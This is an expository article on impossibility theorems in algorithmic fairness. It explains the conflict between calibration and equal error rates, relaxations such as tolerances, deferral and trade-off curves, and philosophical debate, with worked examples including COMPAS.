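More than one rule can reach the unique best pair of error rates. For example, a designer could take 18% of H from the people with a score of 0.9 and another 18% from those with a score of 0.1, and give them all a score of 0.5. Half of these people are truly positive, so the score is still calibrated. This rule changes the scores of 36% of H instead of 53%, and reaches the same generalised FPR of 0.426 and FNR of 0.363. Everyone who already has a score of 0.5 keeps it, so all the changes fall on the people with the most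 informative scores.

The result also holds approximately when the original scores are slightly miscalibrated. Withholding doesn't increase the miscalibration on average, and the errors it produces are close to the lowest possible.

### Two costs are usually too many

Pleiss and colleagues then prove (Theorem 1) that when two groups have different base rates, calibrated scores can match two distinct cost functions across the groups only if the scores are perfect. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is the special case in which the two costs are the generalised FPR and the generalised FNR.

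The proof has four unknowns, the two generalised error rates in each of the two groups. Calibration gives one linear equation per group, and each of the two matched costs gives one more, for a total of four. Setting all four rates to zero satisfies every equation, and if the equations are independent, this is the only solution.

They are not always independent, because the definition lets the weights depend on a group's base rate. On a group's line, the generalised FPR is V/(1 − π) and the generalised FNR is V/π. Any cost is therefore a multiple of V:

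g = [a/(1 − π) + b/π] × V.

Matching two costs across the two groups forces V to zero only if the ratio between the groups' multipliers differs from one cost to the other. When both groups use the same weights, the ratios always differ for distinct costs and different base rates, so the theorem is correct in that case.

Suppose a designer averages the cost over everyone in the group, counting false negative error three times as heavily as false positive error. The weights are then a = 1 − π and b = 3π, and the cost is 4V in every group. If both kinds of error count equally, the cost is 2V. H and L both have a V of 0.138, so they match on both costs (0.552 and 0.276), even though the two cost functions are different and the scores are far from perfect. The proof does not account for this case.

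Another theorem shows that if a score is nearly calibrated and nearly equalises two distinct costs across groups, its generalised error rates must be nearly zero. The theorem's bound is extremely loose, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. For H and L, with the two generalised error rates as the costs, it multiplies any deviation by about 7 trillion.

Solving the equations directly shows that if the scores are calibrated and both gaps are at most δ, no generalised rate in H or L can exceed 3.9δ. L's generalised FNR is at least 0.363, so at least one of the gaps must be 0.09 or more.

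Like the original theorem, Theorem 1 limits average scores, so labels made from calibrated scores can still have equal error rates at one cut-off.

### Three experiments

Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. On each, they compared it with post-processing from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which flips some predictions at random to match both error rates and doesn't try to preserve calibration.

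| | Income | Heart disease | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups | women, men | middle-aged adults, seniors | Black defendants, white defendants |
| Cost to match | generalised FNR | both errors, with misses weighted three times as heavily | generalised FPR |
| Result | matched, but the FPR gap grew | matched with little change | no calibrated match |

The income experiment used census data with 14 features per person to predict who earns more than $50,000. The researchers averaged results from three kinds of model. Women had the higher generalised FNR, so the method withheld scores from men. The two groups then had matching generalised FNRs, and both stayed close to their lines. However, the gap in generalised FPR grew and overall errors rose. The comparison method roughly matched both rates, but its scores for women were no longer calibrated.

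The heart data cover 906 adults in four places. The two age groups had almost the same cost before any adjustment, so the method needed to change little. Pleiss and colleagues call this the only experiment in which the calibrated approach could be viable, though they note that the two groups still experience different kinds of errors.

The cost they used averages over everyone in a group, like the one that breaks Theorem 1. With calibrated scores it equals 4V, so whether the groups match does not depend on the three-to-one weighting.

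In COMPAS, the generalised FPR was higher for Black defendants. Matching it for white defendants would have required scores worse than giving each of them their group's base rate, so no calibrated score could match the two rates.

ProPublica's counts show roughly why. The white base rate is 39%, so a calibrated score can't average more than 0.39 among white defendants with no new arrest. If a score gives each Black defendant either 0.63 (the PPV for Black defendants) or 0.35 (their FOR), it averages about 0.48 among those with no new arrest. The ten COMPAS grades contain more information than two labels, but to lower that average to 0.39 they would have to account for almost a quarter of the variance in outcomes among Black defendants, compared with about 8% for the two labels.

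Pleiss and colleagues conclude that calibration is incompatible with any error-rate constraint in this case. That is too strong if it covers constraints on costs of the kind they used for heart disease. With the same two-value scores, this cost, V, is 0.231 for Black defendants and 0.218 for white defendants, and its maximum for white defendants is 0.239. A designer could therefore equalize V by withholding the scores of about 62% of white defendants, though few people would want that.

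They recommend improving COMPAS's predictions for Black defendants by using more data or more relevant features. Better predictions would reduce the disparity in error rates by reducing the errors themselves.

### What happens to the labels

Generalised error rates describe scores, so two groups can match on them and still have different error rates for yes/no decisions. Suppose a decision-maker gives a positive label to everyone who scores at least 0.5. Everyone in H whose score the method withheld now scores 0.54, so they all get a positive label, including those who started at 0.1.

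| At a cut-off of 0.5 | H before | H after | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FNR of the labels | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FPR of the labels | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Matching the generalised FNR has widened the FNR gap in the labels from 0.08 to 0.11, and the FPR gap from 0.14 to 0.45. At a cut-off of 0.6, the withheld people would all get a negative label instead. H's FNR would rise from 0.33 to 0.68, and H would replace L, whose FNR would be 0.53, as the group with the higher FNR.

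The method's usual name hides this limitation. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, calls it "calibrated equalized odds", and the documentation for its *CalibratedEqOddsPostprocessing* class describes an "equalized odds objective". Equalised odds requires both error rates to match across groups, but the method matches only one. By default, it equalises a weighted combination of the two, so a user who doesn't change this setting may match neither.

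*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested the toolkit's version on models trained on privacy-preserving synthetic data. Of three post-processing methods, it had the most variable results and reduced disparities least consistently. The benchmark compared the groups' true positive rates, selection rates and accuracy, all measured on labels. The method doesn't aim to equalise any of these, so the results are better evidence about the mismatch between scores and labels than about whether the method achieves its own aim.

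### Objections to the method

Pleiss and colleagues were the first to criticise the method, objecting that it equalises costs only by making predictions strictly worse for one group. If neither group's score can be improved, as they assume, any method that keeps calibration and equalises costs must do the same.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of change "levelling down". They are most concerned about cases where the loss to one group doesn't improve performance for the other. Withholding scores is a clear example, because L's scores don't change. In medicine, where an accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself, it would mean ignoring some patients' test results so that their group is diagnosed as badly as another.

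As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum standards that every group must meet. A regulator could, for example, require a generalised FNR of at most 0.30. H meets this standard and L doesn't. Making H's predictions worse would not help the institution comply, so it would have to find better information about L. If no better information exists, the standard only shows that the tool isn't good enough for L.

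Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, add that no group would prefer the outcome, since one group loses and the other is indifferent. This holds if decisions about one group don't affect the other, as with medical tests, but it may fail when the groups compete. If H and L are equally large and an employer interviews only people with a score of 0.9, L's share of the candidates rises from a third to just over half when the method withholds H's scores, so people in L gain from the worse predictions for H.

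The other objection from Pleiss and colleagues is that the method is unfair within a group. It chooses at random who in H keeps an informative score, so a truly negative person's score may change from 0.1 to 0.54. They accept that a different rule might spread the burden more fairly, but point out that it would produce at least as much error in total, and that the errors "will always be tragic to the individuals whom they affect".

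Noriega-Campero and colleagues avoid the coin toss by varying how much information the decision-maker collects. Their model can predict from an incomplete set of features, so the decision-maker can ask more questions about people in the group that is harder to predict and fewer about people in the other group. Each group's score stays close to its line, and its position along that line depends on how many features the model uses.

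They tried this on income data and on a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, where they predicted which households were poor. On both datasets, they could match either generalised error rate, or a weighted cost, without randomising. When both methods were allowed the same average number of features per person, both groups had much lower errors than with random withholding.

The comparison depends on information being costly. Any budget not spent on H can pay for more questions about L, which improves L's predictions. If the decision-maker already has every feature for everyone, there is nothing more to collect about L. Using fewer features for H is then still levelling down, though it does treat people in H alike because the same features count for all of them.

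### Why a sufficient yes/no rule can't do the same

A yes/no rule that satisfies sufficiency can't match even one error rate across groups with different base rates unless that rate is zero, as the formulas for a shared PPV of p and FOR of q showed.

Such a rule is itself a calibrated score with two values, p and q, but it leaves the designer nothing to adjust. Sufficiency fixes the same pair (p, q) for every group. A group's base rate then determines what share of the group gets each label, and therefore its point on the line of calibrated scores.

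Calibration within groups doesn't require the groups to use the same score values. If we treat the labels as scores, the pair (0.78, 0.22) shared by H and L gives generalised FNRs of 0.32 for H and 0.45 for L. A designer can match these rates by giving 94% of H a score of 0.54. The scores are still calibrated in both groups, but H now has three values and L has two, so they no longer act as a yes/no label with a shared meaning.

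H and L don't strictly need different score values, since a third shared value also gives the designer something to adjust. The rule that moved people in H from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 left H with the same three values as L and still gave both groups the same generalised FNR.

With two labels, the designer can gain this freedom only by letting p or q differ between groups. Deciding some of H's labels by coin flip, for example, would lower H's PPV and raise its FOR. The labels would still be calibrated if each came with the correct number for the person's group, but anyone who saw only "positive" would need to know the group to interpret it.

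## How far can the conflict be softened or avoided?

The theorems assume that the rates must be exactly equal, that the outcome is yes or no, that everyone gets a label or a score, and that one set of labels or scores must meet both conditions. A designer who drops any of these assumptions can reduce the conflict somewhat. The size of the reduction depends mostly on the base-rate gap and the accuracy of the predictions.

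### Almost equal instead of equal

In a second theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues require each of their three conditions to hold only within a relative tolerance ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, the average score of true negatives may be 5% higher in one group than in the other. They prove that either the two base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of true positives is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The function f shrinks to zero as ε does.

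The statement of the theorem doesn't specify f, so a designer can't tell from it whether a 5% tolerance helps. The proof does contain a formula:

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

| Tolerance ε | f(ε) |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.11 |
| 2% | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.54 |

The base rates of H and L differ by 0.16. At a tolerance of 1%, the theorem requires true positives to have an average score of at least 0.89 in both groups, but the actual averages are 0.74 and 0.64. At 2%, f is larger than the base-rate gap, so the theorem places no limit on the scores, though this doesn't show that scores within that tolerance exist.

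Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues object in *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) that the average score of truly positive people is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose 98 out of 100 people are truly positive, and a classifier labels two people positive, one of them correctly. Of the 98 people it labels negative, 97 are truly positive, so its FOR is 97/98. If we turn the labels into calibrated scores by giving each person the share of truly positive people among those with the same label, the truly positive people have an average score of 0.98, although the classifier found only one of them.

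They prove a version for yes/no labels. If PPV, FOR, FPR and FNR are all nearly equal across groups, then PPV and TPR must be close to 1 and FOR and FPR close to 0 in both groups, unless the base rates are nearly equal or the labels are almost all reversed. The permitted shortfall is proportional to the tolerance rather than to its square root, so the result is stronger for small tolerances. But they don't state the constant of proportionality, so this theorem doesn't settle the 5% case either.

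### Why many models pass a tolerance test

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality, and that an FPR gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They find that many models can meet three criteria at once if a small margin of error is allowed, and support this with algebra and experiments on five real datasets.

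Their algebra starts with FPR, FNR and accuracy. Given the two base rates and a tolerance for each measure, an equation describes every combination of error rates that qualifies. If all three tolerances equal τ, the equation implies that the FPR and FNR within a group can differ by at most

2τ/(base-rate gap).

Bell and colleagues mention that Black and Brown students in the United States graduate from high school at a rate roughly 10 percentage points lower than white students. With this base-rate gap of 0.10 and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 1, so almost any error rates qualify. With a tolerance of 2 points, the limit is 0.4, and about 64% of all combinations of FPR and FNR still qualify.

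However, Defrance and De Bie's analysis showed that groups with different base rates can have exactly equal FPR, FNR and accuracy whenever the FPR equals the FNR. The tolerance widens this line of exact solutions into a band.

Replacing accuracy with PPV gives criteria that do conflict. Bell and colleagues found this version hard to solve in closed form, so they used approximations. They also report that more models qualify when few resources, such as loans or job interviews, are available.

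H and L show why a small limit helps. Suppose a programme has places for 5% of each group and fills them by lottery from the people with a score of 0.9.

| | H | L | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| FPR | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| FNR | 0.917 | 0.882 | 0.035 |
| FOR | 0.521 | 0.353 | 0.168 |

PPV, FPR and FNR each differ by at most 4 points between H and L. The error rates are close because the rule labels hardly anyone positive, so both FPRs are near 0 and both FNRs are near 1. An actual negative in H is still 35% more likely to be labeled positive than one in L. The FORs differ by 17 points, but FOR is not one of the three criteria.

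The two results are therefore compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues use relative tolerances and require calibration at every score, including the low ones, while Bell and colleagues use absolute tolerances and do not constrain FOR. Their looser test suits a school with 50 tutoring places, which mainly needs to know that the places go to the right students. It suits a court less well, because a low-risk label also has consequences there.

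### A trade-off curve between the two criteria

Gultchin and colleagues suggest asking whether any tool with similar accuracy and calibration has more nearly equal error rates than COMPAS. They trained classifiers to keep the larger of two violations small, that of calibration or that of equal error rates, and report better trade-offs than existing methods on four datasets, including COMPAS.

Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), study the best trade-offs that any predictor could reach. They measure how far a predictor is from each criterion instead of asking whether it passes. For yes/no labels R, groups A and outcomes Y, one version of their measures is

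deviation from error-rate balance = Σ P(a, y) × |P(R = 1 | a, y) − P(R = 1 | y)|,

deviation from sufficiency = Σ P(a, r) × |P(Y = 1 | a, r) − P(Y = 1 | r)|.

The first sum runs over all combinations of group and outcome, and compares each group's rate of positive labels, among people with the same outcome, with the rate in the whole population. The second runs over all combinations of group and label, and does the same for the rate of positive outcomes among people with the same label. Both are averages over people, so a large violation in a small group adds little, a drawback that Benger and Ligett acknowledge. With a single cut-off of 0.5, H and L deviate from error-rate balance by 0.054 and from sufficiency by 0.020.

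The trade-off curve gives the smallest possible deviation from sufficiency for each deviation from error-rate balance. Benger and Ligett prove that the curve is convex. Suppose a designer uses one predictor for a random part of the population and another for the rest, and tells the user which predictor each person got. Each deviation is then a weighted average of the two predictors' deviations, so the designer can reach every point on the line between two achievable points, and sometimes do better.

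In the running example, telling the user nothing gives perfect error-rate balance and a deviation of 0.08 from sufficiency. Reporting everyone's score gives perfect sufficiency and a deviation of 0.08 from error-rate balance. Reporting the scores of a random half gives a deviation of 0.04 from each. The single cut-off of 0.5 does slightly better than reporting the scores of a random fraction of people, which would give a deviation of 0.026 from sufficiency at the same level of error-rate balance.

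When the curve slopes down to zero, its convexity makes it flattest near perfect sufficiency. This favours compromise, because the first small departure from sufficiency can reduce the deviation from error-rate balance by more than later departures of the same size.

The curve is sure to reach zero if group and outcome are independent among people with the same data. This always holds when the data include each person's group. When it fails, the curve may start rising again or never reach zero. A second version of the measures, based on mutual information, shows why:

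deviation from sufficiency = deviation from error-rate balance + I(A; Y) − I(A; R).

Here I(A; Y) and I(A; R) are the information about group carried by the outcome and the prediction, respectively. A prediction can't carry more information about group than the data X it comes from. If I(A; X) is smaller than I(A; Y), no predictor based on those data can satisfy sufficiency. In the extreme case, a tool's inputs have the same distribution in both groups. Its scores then do too, so they can't satisfy sufficiency when base rates differ.

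Removing group membership from the data, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", can therefore make sufficiency impossible to achieve. Processing the predictions afterward can't fix this, because it can't add information about group membership.

The curve allows predictions to take any number of values. For example, reporting scores for only a random half of cases adds a fourth value, "no score", to the original three. A designer who needs exactly two labels can't always mix predictors this way.

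### The sufficient rule closest to error-rate balance

In their work on feasible regions, Benger and Ligett keep sufficiency exact for yes/no labels and relax only error-rate balance. At a shared PPV of p and FOR of q, the deviation from error-rate balance is

K × [π(1 − p) + q(p − π)]/(p − q),

where π is the base rate of the two groups combined and K depends only on the groups' sizes and base rates. At a fixed overall selection rate, a higher PPV never raises the deviation. The best pair therefore lies on the edge of the overlap between the two feasible regions, and the same edge-tracing method that finds the most accurate rule can find it.

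| | FICO | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPV and FOR of the most accurate sufficient rule | 0.912, 0.235 | 0.645, 0.335 |
| PPV and FOR of the sufficient rule closest to balance | 0.928, 0.261 | 0.681, 0.362 |
| Accuracy of the most accurate rule | 0.8676 | 0.6563 |
| Accuracy of the closest rule | 0.8659 | 0.6526 |
| Deviation of the closest rule | 0.0702 | 0.1464 |

Benger and Ligett stress that the rule closest to error-rate balance is almost as accurate as the most accurate rule, but it is also hardly any closer to balance. Putting the most accurate pairs into the formula gives deviations of about 0.071 for FICO and 0.150 for COMPAS, so a designer who chooses the closest rule gives up a little accuracy for an even smaller gain in balance.

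In the COMPAS data, the closest rule keeps the PPV and FOR that Black defendants have under the most accurate single cut-off and changes the white group's values to match. At the base rates implied by the pooled scores, moving from the most accurate sufficient rule to the closest one narrows the FPR gap and widens the FNR gap by about four points each. The single cut-off, which doesn't satisfy sufficiency, has a deviation of only about 0.10.

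H and L follow the same pattern. Their three lowest-cost shared pairs have deviations between 0.096 and 0.101, compared with 0.054 for the single cut-off of 0.5.

### A budget for the violations

Elzayn and Goldin relax both demands together and derive an equation that links the sizes of the violations. It requires only that a score be calibrated for the population as a whole, not within each group. For a yes/no outcome,

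calibration gaps + balance gaps = MSE × [P(H | Y = 1) − P(H | Y = 0)].

MSE is the mean squared difference between score and outcome. The bracket is H's share of all true positives minus its share of all true negatives. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Each term on the left is a weighted sum of differences between H and L. The calibration gaps compare the rates of positives at each score, and the balance gaps compare the average scores at each outcome. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by the shares of H and L among those people. A score that only one group receives therefore has no weight.

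The proof starts from the covariance between group and outcome, which measures how much the two vary together. Splitting it by score separates out the calibration gaps and leaves the covariance between group and score. Splitting this second covariance by outcome separates out the balance gaps. For a yes/no outcome, the remainder simplifies to the budget.

For H and L the budget is 0.138 × 0.161, or 0.022. Their scores are calibrated within groups, so the balance gaps account for all of it. If everyone had a score of 0.46 instead, the balance gaps would be zero, but the MSE would rise to 0.248 and the budget to 0.040, and the calibration gaps would account for all of it. The exact theorem follows because all the gaps can be zero only if the MSE or the bracket is zero.

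The equation also applies to yes/no labels. The calibration gaps are then the gaps in PPV and FOR, and the balance gaps are the gaps in TPR and FPR, each multiplied by the whole population's PPV − FOR. That difference is 0.30 in ProPublica's counts.

| Black minus white | Gap | Weight | Share of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPV | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| FOR | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
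| TPR | 0.197 | 0.031 | 0.0062 |
| FPR | 0.214 | 0.040 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The gaps in PPV and FOR are much smaller than the gaps in error rates, but they use 44% of the budget. A one-point gap in PPV or FOR uses about as much of it as a three-point gap in error rates, because the COMPAS labels carry so little information. If the weights and the MSE stayed the same, removing the error-rate gaps would raise the gaps in PPV and FOR to about 12 points on average, and removing the gaps in PPV and FOR would raise the error-rate gaps to about 37.

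The equation also shows how large the gaps must be, which the approximate theorems don't specify. If no gap is larger than δ, the left-hand side can't exceed δ × P(H) × P(L) × (1 + PPV − FOR). For labels with the same MSE and PPV − FOR as COMPAS at ProPublica's cut-off, at least one of the four gaps must therefore be more than 8 percentage points, so they can't all be kept within 5.

More accurate labels would nearly meet that tolerance. For example, a classifier for groups with the same base rates as H and L might have an FPR of 0.175 and an FNR of 0.125 in H, and an FPR of 0.125 and an FNR of 0.175 in L. The PPVs would then be 0.854 in H and 0.802 in L, and the FORs 0.151 and 0.109, so all four gaps would be about 5 points or less. This classifier would be 85% accurate in both groups, whereas the scores of H and L allow at most 78%.

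Elzayn and Goldin tested the equation on COMPAS and three other datasets. On COMPAS, adding features to their models lowered the MSE, and the sum of the gaps fell with it, closely matching the equation. Methods from two fairness toolkits tended to shrink one kind of gap while enlarging another, and they also raised the sum by making predictions less accurate.

Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements, but this holds only for the sum of the gaps. The gaps have signs, so a bias against H at one score can cancel a bias against L at another. A more accurate model has a smaller sum but may have larger individual gaps. A regulator who cares about the worst gap has to check it separately.

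### Outcomes that are not yes or no

When the outcome is a quantity such as days in hospital, the budget becomes the covariance between a group's share of the people at each outcome level and the average prediction error at that level. It is no longer tied to the MSE. Positive and negative terms in this covariance can cancel, which is why the hospital model could meet every condition without predicting perfectly.

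Another example from Elzayn and Goldin works the same way. Outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0.75 for everyone whose outcome is above 0.5 and 0.25 for everyone else.

They also prove that the conflict returns when two conditions both hold. A group's share must only rise or only fall as the outcome increases, and the average predictions for two outcome levels must never differ by more than the levels themselves. The example breaks the second condition, because outcomes of 0.49 and 0.51 get predictions of 0.25 and 0.75. Both conditions always hold for a yes/no outcome, since there are only two levels and scores can't differ by more than 1.

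Benger and Ligett give an exception to the conflict for categorical outcomes. Suppose the outcome is a student's pattern of right and wrong answers to three questions, and the prediction is the number of right answers. Students in one group answer each question correctly with probability 1/2, and those in the other with probability 1/4. Error-rate balance holds because the pattern determines the number, so students with the same pattern get the same prediction in both groups. Sufficiency also holds because students with the same number of right answers have the same distribution of patterns in both groups. For example, among students with two right answers, each of the three possible patterns is equally likely in both groups. The prediction is still imperfect, since a prediction of two doesn't determine which question the student got wrong.

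These exceptions can't help a court that wants to know whether a defendant will be arrested again, because that outcome has only two values.

### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues drop the assumption that everyone gets a label. Their tool passes some people on to another decision-maker, such as a judge or a more expensive test, and equalises PPV, FOR, FPR and FNR among the rest.

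The method chooses whom to pass on by lottery, with chances that depend on score and group, so that the remaining members of each group have the same distribution of scores. If the target share at score s is t(s), the group's original share is w(s), and the tool passes on a fraction D of the group, the chance of passing on a person with score s is

1 − (1 − D) × t(s)/w(s).

As with random withholding, the remaining scores are still calibrated. The remaining parts of the two groups then have equal base rates, so the theorems no longer apply. Any rule that ignores group membership gives both parts equal PPV, FOR, FPR and FNR.

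In the running example, the tool can pass on half of the people in H with a score of 0.9 and 40% of the people in L with a score of 0.1, which is 20% of each group. Among those who remain in each group, 25% have a score of 0.9, 37.5% a score of 0.5 and 37.5% a score of 0.1, so both groups have a base rate of 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, both groups have a PPV of 0.66, a FOR of 0.10, an FPR of 0.39 and an FNR of 0.08.

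Canetti and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS scores of 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants.

| Whom the tool passes on | Share of all decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Only Black defendants | about 36% |
| Only white defendants | about 25% |
| Equal shares of both groups | about 25% |

In all three versions, the tool mostly makes no decision about people with very high or very low scores, about whom it has the most information. An alternative is to set two cut-offs per group and make no decision about the people between them, which removes the uncertain cases instead. On the COMPAS data, this approximately equalised PPV and FOR while leaving fewer than 20% of defendants without a decision, but the rule was much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones.

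Two cut-offs can sometimes equalise all four measures. Canetti and colleagues found an example only for groups with equal base rates, but it is also possible for H and L, whose base rates differ. The tool labels positive three-quarters of the people in H who score 0.9 and everyone in L who does. It labels negative everyone in H who scores 0.1 and 40% of the people in L who do. Both groups then have a PPV of 0.90 and a FOR, FPR and FNR of 0.10. However, the tool makes no decision about the remaining 40% of H and 60% of L.

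The main objection, which Canetti and colleagues raise themselves, is that the theorems still apply to the whole process. In the version that passes on 20% of each group, 90% of the people the next decision-maker receives from H are positive, compared with 10% of those from L. Even if that decision-maker never makes a mistake, the final decisions differ between the groups on every measure.

| Whole process, with a perfect second stage | H | L |
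| --- | --- | --- |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| FOR | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| FPR | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| FNR | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Canetti and colleagues reply that a process with a reliable second stage might still count as procedurally fair. Their argument is more plausible for a follow-up medical test than for a bail hearing, since judges make errors and have biases. Waiting for the second stage can also cause harm. A defendant may stay in jail until the next hearing, and a delayed loan can hurt a poor applicant more than a rich one.

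Even the first stage's error rates depend on how an analyst counts the people it leaves undecided. Suppose a tool labels half of the true negatives as positive and defers a decision on the other half. Its FPR is 1 if the analyst leaves out the deferred people, and 0.5 if the analyst counts them as correct decisions. Canetti and colleagues leave them out, and acknowledge that this choice is a value judgement.

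### Calibrated scores, balanced decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar drop the assumption that one set of scores or labels must satisfy both calibration and equal error rates. They require calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the labels.

They assume that a decision-maker applies one cut-off t to everybody, and ask when a designer can supply calibrated scores that lead to equal error rates. With calibrated scores, each group's PPV is the average score of its members with positive labels, and its FOR is the average score of those with negative labels. People with scores of at least t get positive labels and the rest get negative ones, so each group's PPV must be at least t and its FOR must be below t. Conversely, if the available information allows labels with equal error rates that meet these limits, the designer can score each person with their group's PPV if their label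 is positive, or its FOR if their label is negative. These scores are calibrated, and applying the cut-off t to them gives the same labels.

Equal error rates give H the higher PPV and the higher FOR, so the only checks needed are that L's PPV is at least t and that H's FOR is below t.

For example, both groups can reach an FPR and an FNR of 0.22 if the designer gives a positive label to everyone with a score of 0.9, 41% of the people in H with a score of 0.5, and 78% of the people in L with a score of 0.5.

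| | H | L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New score for people labelled positive | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| New score for people labelled negative | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| FPR | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| FNR | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Any cut-off between 0.25 and 0.68 turns these scores into labels with equal error rates. The designer can accommodate any cut-off from about 0.18 to 0.82 by choosing other labels. Above 0.82 the method fails because no labels with equal error rates give L such a high PPV.

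The new scores carry less information than the old ones. If the cut-off is 0.5, the designer can limit the loss by letting people with positive labels keep their original scores of 0.9 or 0.5. But people who had 0.5 and lose the lottery must share a score with those who had 0.1, because otherwise they would reach the cut-off. The designer also has to know the cut-off in advance. If a bank applied a cut-off of 0.7 to the scores in the table, it would lend to nobody in L.

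## Does the impossibility mean that some unfairness is unavoidable?

The theorems show that certain equalities can't all hold when base rates differ, but not whether breaking one of them wrongs anybody. To conclude that some unfairness is unavoidable, we need the further premise that fairness requires both calibration and equal error rates. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that this premise would make almost every prediction about groups a moral dilemma, since base rates almost always differ. Much of the literature accepts the dilemma, and Nielsen and Stewart call the genre of this literature "tragedy". Several philosophers instead reject the premise, though they disagree about which of the two conditions fairness doesn't require.

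### Does fairness require equal error rates?

Long argues that the impossibility doesn't make unfairness unavoidable. A decision under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and in Long's view it is fair if the decision-maker gives everyone's interests their proper weight. The cut-off reflects that weight, so a judge who considers needless detention very bad will set a high one. If needless detention is equally bad for everyone, the same cut-off should apply to everyone.

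On this view, miscalibration is unfair because it works like a hidden double standard. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone who scores 8 is detaining Black defendants on weaker evidence.

A gap in false positive rates can arise without a double standard. Long gives the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course in which some papers deserve an A and the rest a B.

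| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in section 2 who wrongly got a B might complain that being in that section made the mistake four times as likely. Long replies that the student has no reason to prefer being in section 1, because the teacher grades both sections the same way. Long argues that people who have no reason to prefer being in another group can't complain that the procedure was unfair to them as members of their own.

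Long puts the student's risk at 20% in either section because one B in five is wrong. But that is the risk for someone who already has a B. A student who knows that her paper deserves an A, and is still waiting for the grade, belongs to a group whose risk is 10% in one section and 40% in the other. Also, 10% of the As are wrong in section 1 and 40% in section 2, so the grades have equal PPV but not equal FOR.

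The argument still works if the same paper would get the same grade in either section. In that case, the A papers in section 2 were harder to recognise, and changing sections would not have helped anyone. The grading is therefore fair because it applies a single standard to both sections, whether or not their PPVs are equal.

Long's argument counts against sufficiency for yes/no labels as well as against equal error rates. At the shared pair (0.78, 0.22), people in H with a score of 0.5 are about twice as likely to get a positive label as people in L with the same score. If a positive label means detention, those people in H have good reason to wish they were in L. The argument instead supports calibrated scores with one cut-off for everyone.

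Long also argues that equalising error rates can hurt the group it is meant to help. If a programme gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, Black defendants would again have the higher FPR, but a false positive would now be someone who got money and was not later rearrested. To equalise the rates, the programme would have to set a higher bar for Black defendants.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If many people in a community are already in jail needlessly, each further detention may do more damage there. That extra harm would justify a higher cut-off for the community, whatever the base rates were.

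### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives an example in which a seemingly fair predictor violates most of the criteria. Everyone in a population gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and the room plays no part in the prediction.

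Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| FOR | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| FNR | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Hedden collects eleven statistical criteria from the literature, and this predictor violates every one except calibration within groups. The gaps between the rooms arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain them, since the base rates are equal. If the predictor is nevertheless fair, none of the ten criteria it violates is necessary for fairness. Neither error-rate balance nor sufficiency for labels would then be required, so the supposed dilemma would disappear.

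A reply, *People are not coins* (2022), holds that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, while a risk score gives the rate of positives among people with the same recorded features. If an agency recorded other features, the same person could get a different score, so we can always ask whether the agency chose the right features.

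Hedden partly anticipates this. The argument also works for predicting reoffending with any calibrated predictor, as long as people are assigned to the two rooms at random. But the gaps are harmless because the assignment is random. Two large random groups would have nearly the same mix of scores, so large gaps between them would be a fluke. Large gaps between racial groups have causes, such as schooling and policing. The example shows that a gap isn't unfair in itself, but, as Hedden accepts, a gap between real groups may still be a sign of unfairness.

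### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, uses that idea to defend error rates. She argues that equal predictive values concern what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what we do. What we should do also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A doctor may recommend rabies shots for a baby who almost certainly wasn't bitten by a bat, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one.

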